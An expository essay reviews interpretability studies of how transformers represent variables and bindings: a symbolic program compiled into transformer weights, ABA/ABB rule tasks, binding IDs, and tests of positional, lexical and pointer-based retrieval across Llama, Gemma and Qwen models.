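Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, take the opposite route from researchers who open up a trained model. They write a symbolic program and translate it into the weights of a transformer, so they know what every connection does. Their task is to infer a template from one solved example. An example in the same format would be:

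```
the old barn was painted by my sister  →  painted ( my sister , the old barn )
a tall stranger was followed by two dogs  →

answer: followed ( two dogs , a tall stranger )
```

The template is "x was V by y → V ( y , x )". It is harder than ABA in one respect, because a variable can stand for a phrase of any length. The task also includes templates over random symbols, so that a model can't get the answer from its knowledge of English.

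Their program is a production system, a type of program that early AI researchers used to model human thought. It consists of rules called productions, each with a condition and an action. The conditions can only check whether certain variables have certain values, and the actions can only write values into variables. A simplified production for the last step of an ABA prompt might be:

```
IF    this position needs "role A, line 3"
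AND   another position has "role A, line 3"
THEN  copy the token from that position
```

One part of the program parses the prompt by attaching labels to each symbol, such as which phrase of the template it belongs to. Symbols in the same phrase share a label, so the program can treat "the old barn" as a unit. A second part uses the labels to generate the answer one symbol at a time. Smolensky and colleagues then translate the program into a transformer:

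| In the production system | In the transformer |
|---|---|
| The variables attached to one symbol | The residual stream at that position |
| One variable, such as "role" | A subspace of the stream |
| A value, such as "A" | A vector in that subspace |
| A production | A layer |
| Checking the condition | Matching a query with keys |
| Carrying out the action | Adding a value vector to the stream |

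The production above would work much like one of Yang and colleagues' retrieval heads. The query contains "role A" and "line 3", the key at "ks" matches both, and the value contains "ks". Smolensky and colleagues' transformer also has a counterpart to symbolic induction heads, since its layers can search for an earlier symbol with the same abstract label as well as for an earlier occurrence of the same symbol.

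They prove that their programming language is Turing-universal, meaning it can express any computation a computer can perform. This shows how much such a transformer could do, but it isn't evidence that trained models use variables, because a universal language can also express a long list of memorised answers.

Smolensky and colleagues limit their result to what a transformer can compute, not what it can learn, and leave trained language models to future work. They also removed the MLPs, because the task only requires copying symbols, and made attention all-or-nothing, so that it goes to positions that match exactly. Attention in a trained model is much less clear-cut, as in the symbol abstraction heads of Llama-3.1 70B.

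Fodor and Pylyshyn had already accepted that a network can implement a symbol system. The construction adds a precise description of one way to do this, which researchers can compare with the mechanisms they find in trained models. If the two match, Smolensky and colleagues would consider symbolic theory vindicated.

### "Copy the first" and "copy the second"

There is a simpler way to describe what a model does with ABA and ABB. With three items, the rules amount to "copy the first" and "copy the second". A model that only kept track of places in a line could pass for one that uses variables at every stage:

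| Where | With variables | With places |
|---|---|---|
| Third item of a solved line | "This is an A" | "This matches the first item" |
| Final "^" | "An A comes next" | "Repeat the first item" |
| Unfinished line | Find the A | Find the first item |

The explanations in both columns predict the same patching effects and attention patterns, and both predict that the representation should carry over to new tokens. The objection is also consistent with Yang and colleagues' own account, because they propose that symbol abstraction heads build a variable from an item's relative position.

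The decoder's success on new tokens can't separate the two columns, because in its prompts "role A" always coincides with "first item".

The four-item rules also do little to distinguish roles from positions. In ABCB the answer is always the second item, and in ABCC it is always the third. In AABA, A is both the first and the second item, so a pointer to either position gives the right token. Yang and colleagues used these rules only to study the queries and keys of symbolic induction heads. Those queries and keys mainly track an item's position, as the simpler description requires. Yang and colleagues didn't test whether the values that these heads copy represent a role or a position.

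However, "copy the first" is a rule about position, not a surface statistic. A programmer can write `items[0]` instead of `a`, and the program will still work. A pointer to a position has invariance, because it works for any content, and indirection, because it fetches that content from somewhere else. Even if the objection is right, then, the model has some symbolic machinery, but possibly very little. It might have learned "first" and "second" as separate special cases, whereas a general system of addresses would handle the eleventh item as well as the first.

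### Binding IDs

Binding research uses longer lists. In a typical prompt, several people each love a different food, and the model has to say what one of them loves. The names and foods are familiar words, but the pairings are new in every prompt.

*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed that models link entities to their attributes with binding IDs, which are vectors shared by both members of a pair. To answer a question about one member, the model looks for the word with the same binding ID.

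In one experiment, swapping the stored activations of two foods did not change which person the model matched with each food. This suggests that the model does not look up answers by their location in the prompt, because the swap should then have swapped the answers too.

This shows that the ID moves with the activation, but not what the ID represents. The ID could encode "second pair" and still encode it after an experimenter moves it somewhere else. The same doubt applies to the IDs in Li and Webb's small networks.

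### Places, partners and direct pointers

According to *Mixing Mechanisms*, most researchers have thought that models retrieve a bound word through its group's place in the list. Prakash and colleagues (2025), for example, found good evidence for this view with two or three groups. They also described a "lookback", in which the model later uses attention to retrieve information about one word through the word bound to it. Retrieval by place resembles the objection about ABA and ABB, although it concerns a different task. But earlier studies found that a group's place explained the models' answers much less well when there were seven groups.

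*Mixing Mechanisms* tested lists of up to 20 groups in nine models of the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. It compares retrieval by place with two other mechanisms. A lexical mechanism uses the word in the question to find its partner. A reflexive mechanism uses a pointer that leads directly to the answer word. The experimenters designed pairs of prompts in which each mechanism predicts a different answer:

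In the original prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the alternative prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves.

answer: tea              answer: pie
```

In one experiment, researchers copied the residual stream at the last token from an alternative prompt into the original, just before the model retrieves the answer. If the stream encodes "second group", the model should answer "jam". If it encodes "Ann's partner", the model should answer "ale", and if it contains a pointer to "pie", the model should answer "pie".

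In Gemma-2 2B, a group's position almost entirely determined the answer for the first and last of 20 groups. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of the answers, and many of the others came from groups near the one that position predicted. A pointer in a computer program doesn't return values from neighbouring addresses like this.

The other two mechanisms are more precise. Which one the model uses depends on word order, because each word can draw information only from earlier words. In "Tim loves tea", the model can store information about Tim at "tea", but not the reverse, so to answer "Who loves tea?" it needs a pointer back to "Tim". As expected, the model relied on the reflexive mechanism to retrieve the first word of a group and mainly on the lexical mechanism to retrieve the last.

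The experimenters combined the three mechanisms in a formula that gives each group *i* a score:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the three mechanisms select. N is a bell curve around i_P, whose width σ depends on the place, and a bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. The weights w come from fitting the formula to the model's answers, and w_lex and w_ref can vary with the group. The experimenters then compared its predictions with the model's probabilities on combinations of groups that they had not used for fitting. A similarity of 1 means perfect agreement:

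| What the formula includes | Question about 1st word of a group | 2nd word | 3rd word |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Exact place only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Blurred place only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Partner and direct pointer only | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Equal chance for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Predicting the model's answer from an exact position works slightly worse than assuming that every group is equally likely. Much of this failure comes from ignoring near misses, since an approximate position alone predicts the answer much better. The model seems to combine approximate information about where the answer is with precise information about particular words.

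A further experiment provides good evidence of indirection. The direct pointer is hard to distinguish from the answer itself, because both would produce "pie". The experimenters therefore changed the alternative prompt so that its answer, such as "cod", did not appear in the original prompt. Patching the layer just before retrieval didn't make the model answer "cod", but patching one layer later did. At the earlier layer, the stream apparently contained a pointer to "cod", which had nothing to refer to in the original prompt.

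However, this pointer depends on content. "Pie" belongs to the second group in one prompt and the third in the other, yet the pointer still leads to it, so the pointer must carry something that identifies "pie". The lexical mechanism similarly depends on "Ann". Only the place is the same whatever words fill the list, and it is imprecise in long lists. On this task, then, models seem to get invariance and precision from different mechanisms, whereas a variable in a program provides both.

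These results don't transfer directly to ABA and ABB. In the abstract prompt pair, patching symbolic induction heads shifts the model towards "ixe". A direct pointer to "ks" can't explain this shift, because it would leave the answer at "ks", but a pointer to a role or position could. However, the unfinished line has only two items, and a pointer to a position should work best for the first and last items in a line. ABA and ABB therefore can't show whether the model uses an exact variable or a representation of position that would become less precise in a longer line. Niu and colleagues' four-word test gives some reason to suspect the second, because Pythia was much worse at repeating the middle words than the first or last.

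Blurring doesn't by itself rule out an underlying symbol system. People also remember the start and end of a list best, and they get lost in sentences with many nested clauses. Some linguists attribute the difficulty with nested clauses to limited memory rather than a lack of grammatical rules, and Griffiths and colleagues note that the same explanation may apply to some failures of neural networks. It fits a system that loses an item better than one that systematically confuses the item with its neighbours.

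### What a network without attention shows

Li and Webb also trained a plain MLP, which has no attention, and its flip rate was 100%, the same as their transformer's. This is compatible with Fodor and Pylyshyn's view, since the same program can run on different machines. But two networks can have the same flip rate without running the same program.

The MLP always receives the five tokens of its prompt in the same five places. It could solve the task with a switch g, which is 1 under ABA and 0 under ABB:

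output = g · x₄ + (1 − g) · x₅

Here x₄ and x₅ represent the two items of the unfinished line, "ks" and "ixe". The network would have to compare the third token with the first two to set g. Adding the average difference between the rules would then flip g, whatever the tokens were, and change the answer from "ks" to "ixe". Such a network has an invariant representation of the rule, but x₄ and x₅ are wired to the output in advance, so it doesn't search for anything or follow a pointer. Nobody knows whether the MLP works this way, but a network that did would pass the test. The flip rate can therefore detect an invariant signal that controls the answer, but not indirection.

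The MLP result fits Griffiths and colleagues' position well. They stress that networks show symbol-like abilities only after training on data that symbolic systems produced, such as language, mathematics and computer code. Li and Webb's prompts are an extreme case, because a program generated them from exact rules. Different networks might each learn to approximate those rules in a different way.

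### Models that reason in writing

Most of the evidence for or against variables comes from open models of 2024 or earlier. Yang and colleagues studied GPT-2 and three families of models from 2024, and *Mixing Mechanisms* used the same three families. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the main commercial model in the work on attribution graphs, also dates from 2024. A few studies used newer Qwen3 models, but only small ones. The tasks are short, and the model usually has to answer in a single forward pass. The strongest models of 2026 can write thousands of words before they answer, and GPT-6 Astra made up its own notation for the games in ARC-AGI-3.

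*Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* defends the idea, which connectionists proposed about 40 years ago, that the important symbols are the ones on the page. It argues that people are not naturally good at formal logic but are good at recognising patterns. Writing symbols down turns a hard inference into a series of steps that a person can see at a glance. With practice, people learn to do some of this in their heads, though never perfectly. On this view, a symbol system is a tool that both people and language models use, and is distinct from the intelligence that uses it.

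The essay's main example is the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2024, a Google DeepMind system that had to reason in Lean, a formal language for computer-checkable proofs, reached the silver-medal standard. In 2025, a system that reasoned in ordinary language reached gold. More recently, a language model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for almost 90 years. The comparison between the two Olympiad systems is suggestive at best, because the underlying models presumably improved in the meantime. The essay also concedes that the full details of how models obtained the recent results are not public.

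Even if the most important symbols are on the page, the model still has to read them correctly. If it writes "let x be the first item" and uses x again several pages later, a forward pass has to connect the second x with the first and retrieve what it stands for. *Mixing Mechanisms* suggests how hard this long-distance binding can be. When filler sentences between the groups added 10,000 tokens to Gemma-2 2B's prompt, the lexical mechanism became weaker, and information about place almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group.

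A model that reasons in writing can avoid some of this by restating what x means as it goes, which would reduce its need for exact variables inside a forward pass. Its training might also strengthen those variables, because mathematics and code often use the same name for different things in different places. The experiments on small networks make this strengthening plausible, since more varied data gave them more abstract representations. But those networks answered in a single forward pass and never learned to write out their reasoning.
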